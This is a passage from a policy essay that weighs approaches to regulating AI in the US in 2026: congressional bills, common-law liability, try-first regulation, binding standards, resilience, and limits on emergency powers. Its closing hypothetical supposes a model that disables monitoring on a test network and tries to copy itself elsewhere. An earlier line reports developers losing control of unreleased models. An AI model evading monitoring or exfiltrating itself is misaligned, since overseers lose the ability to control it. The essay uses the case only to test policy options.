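The fourth premise is the weakest, at least for Congress, which enacted only 27 laws in 2023. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, listed more than 150 AI bills from the Congress of 2023–24, and Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens more by September 2026. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That vote protected the states' freedom to regulate but imposed no duties on developers.

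After the incidents of summer 2026, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, a deal still seemed a long way off (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The next Congress appears keener to regulate, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that its bills will have to survive a presidential veto.

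The executive branch can act within days, as it did when it restricted Fable 5 in June. But Bailey wrote in mid-July that it had still published no official notice explaining why it had imposed or lifted the restrictions. Acting fast without preparation produced the kind of arbitrary intervention that Winter and Bullock want to avoid.

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on 1 March 2027, most of its measures would not apply until September 2028, 18 months later. A developer that released a major model every six months would have released three in the meantime. Winter and Bullock are right that institutions take years to build, but a binding law with a delayed start also gives the regulator time to prepare. If Congress waits for clear evidence before it votes, the 18 months will start only after that wait.

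### The case for the common law

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) doubts that new technology usually needs new law. He would rely mainly on the common law, the general rules that judges develop case by case on matters such as negligence, contract and defamation.

These rules cover more than one might expect, including defamation by machine. Defamation law applies when somebody culpably publishes a damaging falsehood, even if no human wrote it. It could therefore apply to ChatGPT's false statement that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. A Georgia court dealt with something similar in 1983, when a phone book printed a garage's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear".

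Liability for physical harm is harder to establish when nobody can trace a crash to a particular flaw in a neural network. Courts could hold the maker liable without proof of fault, as they already do for manufacturing defects. They could also presume carelessness if that kind of accident does not normally happen without it. This doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur*, proved useful in the lawsuits over Toyota cars that accelerated by themselves.

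A standard such as reasonable care also adapts without a vote, because a court can ask what a careful developer would have done with the knowledge available at the time. Dickinson contrasts courts with legislators and agencies, who have to guess at the future, hear mostly from large companies, and struggle to update their rules.

His argument is strong for the ordinary harms that make up most AI disputes but much weaker for catastrophes, because courts can't make a company pay more than it has. Hashim and colleagues give Anthropic's value at its stock market flotation as $1.3 trillion. If a company worth that much caused $5 trillion of damage, it could pay for about a quarter at most, and probably far less, since its shares would have collapsed. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives such a company too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

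Bullock (2026) considers liability compatible with radical optionality and mentions Gabriel Weil's proposal to add compulsory insurance and punitive damages. Reporting duties would also help courts, because a victim who sues needs evidence of what the company knew. Even Dickinson and Frazier accept "targeted, temporary statutes" for truly novel risks that affect the whole system.

### Trying first

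Frazier instead proposes trying a technology first and regulating it later. Companies would develop and spread the technology, officials would respond to proven harms with narrow rules they can revise, and legislators would then extend the rules that work.

The gains from trying a technology before regulating it can be very large. Shipping 100 pounds (45 kg) of goods upriver from New Orleans to Louisville cost $5 in 1815 and 25 cents in 1860. Strict early inspections might have saved lives, but they might also have delayed those gains and kept more travellers on horses, which also killed people. Frazier concludes that nobody can know whether stricter rules would have been better overall. He is more confident that Congress should have collected better evidence and set dates to revisit its law.

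He says that his remedy for AI "is not deregulation" and wants governments to invest first in the capacity to identify risks. That is close to radical optionality, but he would wait for proven harm, while Winter and Bullock would act on good evidence of an intolerable risk. Steamboats exploded one at a time, so engineers and legislators could learn from each disaster. Waiting for proven harm may also work for chatbots that give bad medical advice, but it works badly for a danger whose first proven harm could be a pandemic.

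### Binding standards now

On 16 September 2026, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate to demand binding safety standards set by the government, not by AI companies. They also want compulsory independent audits and a federal law that leaves states free to go further.

The letter argues that the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts show the limits of voluntary transparency. Developers had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and their promises extend "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". A binding standard also protects careful companies. A developer that delays a model for two months of extra testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, unless the law requires the rival to do the same.

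The coalition asks Congress to empower the government to set standards, which is different from writing them into a statute. Congress could create the power now and leave an agency to fill in the details and revise them as models change. This avoids much of the danger of early mistakes, and Winter and Bullock already favour letting agencies update definitions. The main difficulty is that the agency may lack expertise. The letter does not say what the standards should contain, and a regulator with too few experts might copy the companies' own standards.

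### Resilience

Kapoor and colleagues reject two views they consider common: that superintelligence will sweep existing institutions aside, and that society should protect its institutions from change. They regard AI as transformative but expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out that idea in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. *AI as Normal Technology* counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

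They therefore want to reform institutions and make society resilient enough to withstand misuse and accidents, whichever model is involved. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Hospitals that can keep treating patients during a cyberattack are safer whether the attacker uses an American model, a foreign one or none. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think controls on a few developers can be the only protection.

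The best argument for this position is that it does not require predicting which model will be dangerous. But resilience takes time to build. A water company may need years to replace old control software, while an attacker needs only a model that can exploit it. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", so resilience is compatible with a temporary limit on a particular model. They object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself.

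### Whether flexibility is a polite form of delay

A politician who doesn't want to restrict AI companies can appear to be acting by supporting a research programme, a testing centre and a study of flexible rules. Winter and Bullock are specific about preparation but vague about when it should end. They write that government should respond decisively "if it ever becomes clear that regulation is needed", but they don't say what evidence would make it clear. A company that opposes a rule can always argue that the evidence isn't clear yet.

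They can reply that transparency and reporting duties would bind companies from the start, with audits to follow, and that a government with good information is more likely to act. They also argue that their proposals have a better chance of becoming law, so people who want stricter rules should support these proposals in the meantime. This argument has weakened since they published it in April 2026, because by December members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

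A statute could make delay harder by giving the regulator 60 days, after testers find a specified dangerous capability, to restrict the model or publish its reasons for not doing so. Bailey proposes a "response ladder" that links each level of severity to an action chosen beforehand. Supporters of flexibility who reject every possible trigger do not want to regulate later either, so proposing such a ladder would also test their sincerity.

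### How governments abuse emergency powers

Governments can misuse powers they hold in reserve. Bullock concedes that giving agencies new authority may look like trusting them not to invent reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock mostly propose powers to collect information, which are hard to use against an opponent. They deliberately avoided expanding emergency powers such as those in the Defense Production Act.

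Winter and Bullock illustrate this with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. They think the government was abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. But they add that, in a real emergency, people might want the government to be able to cut off or alter a model quickly.

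Congress has tried to restrain emergency powers before. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 required both chambers to consider every six months whether to end each emergency a president had declared, but they ignored this duty for decades. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors have renewed it every year since. A limit that depends on Congress choosing to vote is weak.

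An independent regulator has also become harder to create. A reader's comment under Bullock's article points out that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Winter and Bullock rely partly on White House oversight to restrain agencies, but that oversight does not help when the White House is the source of the abuse.

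That leaves limits in the statute and review by judges. A draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico published in October 2026, has both. It would let the government block a model only if the threatened damage or casualties exceeded a high threshold, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Neely (2026) writes in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge for the block, and that the risk would have to be imminent.

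These limits would make abuse difficult, but they could also hinder legitimate action. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, and fears that passing it would prevent a stronger law. After similar complaints from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

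Judicial review is valuable but slow and unpredictable. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one of the designations of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The dispute began before Winter and Bullock wrote about it in April, so a small company in Anthropic's position might have gone bankrupt while waiting for a ruling.

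A better design would let officials act briefly without a judge's approval. Federal judges can already issue an emergency order without hearing the other side, and it normally expires within 14 days. An AI regulator could hold back a model for a similar period, after which it would need to persuade a judge, in private if the evidence was secret. The regulator should have to show that the danger is serious and specific, but not that it is imminent. Officials would then have time to respond to a real threat, and a president who wanted to punish a company would soon have to produce evidence.

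### A severe risk and three months to decide

Suppose a developer's current model has twice switched off monitoring on a test network and tried to copy itself elsewhere. Government testers reproduce the behaviour once in 40 attempts. They suspect the next model, due in three months, will do it more often and more skilfully, but they can't prove it.

Three months is too short for Congress to pass a contested statute or for an agency to complete an ordinary rule. It is also too short to recruit a testing team. The government has to use whatever staff and powers it already has. None of the rival positions was written for this case, but their supporters would probably want the following:

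| Position | What government does before the release | What has to be true for this to work |
|---|---|---|
| Radical optionality | Obtains the developer's records, runs more tests, consults allies, and restricts the model if a conditional rule allows it | Congress created the staff, duties and conditional rule earlier |
| Common law | Leaves the decision to the developer, which risks greater liability because it knew of the danger | The developer could pay for the harm |
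| Try first | Measures the behaviour and drafts a narrow, temporary rule in case harm follows | The first harm is small enough to learn from |
| Coalition letter | Holds the model back until an independent audit shows that it meets a government standard | The standard covers this behaviour |
| Resilience | Warns likely targets and helps them strengthen their defences | They can finish in time |

The common-law position is stronger here than it looks. The developer's lawyers would warn its executives that the test results could appear in court, and that warning might delay the release without any official order. But executives who believed a rival was about to overtake them might release the model anyway.

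Whether government should delay a model's release depends on what it can do with the time. Suppose a two-month delay costs $4 billion, and the model has a 10% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. The delay is worth its cost only if testers have more than a 40% chance of finding and fixing the problem in those two months. At 60%, it prevents $6 billion of expected damage, but at 20% it prevents only $2 billion.

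The power to delay a model's release is therefore much more useful to a government with skilled testers, which supports Winter and Bullock's emphasis on capacity. But testers who find the problem can't prevent harm if the developer ignores them and no official can intervene. Neither the testers nor the power to delay can be put in place in three months, so Congress would do better to fund the testers and create a narrow power to delay releases at the same time, leaving detailed technical standards until the testers know more.
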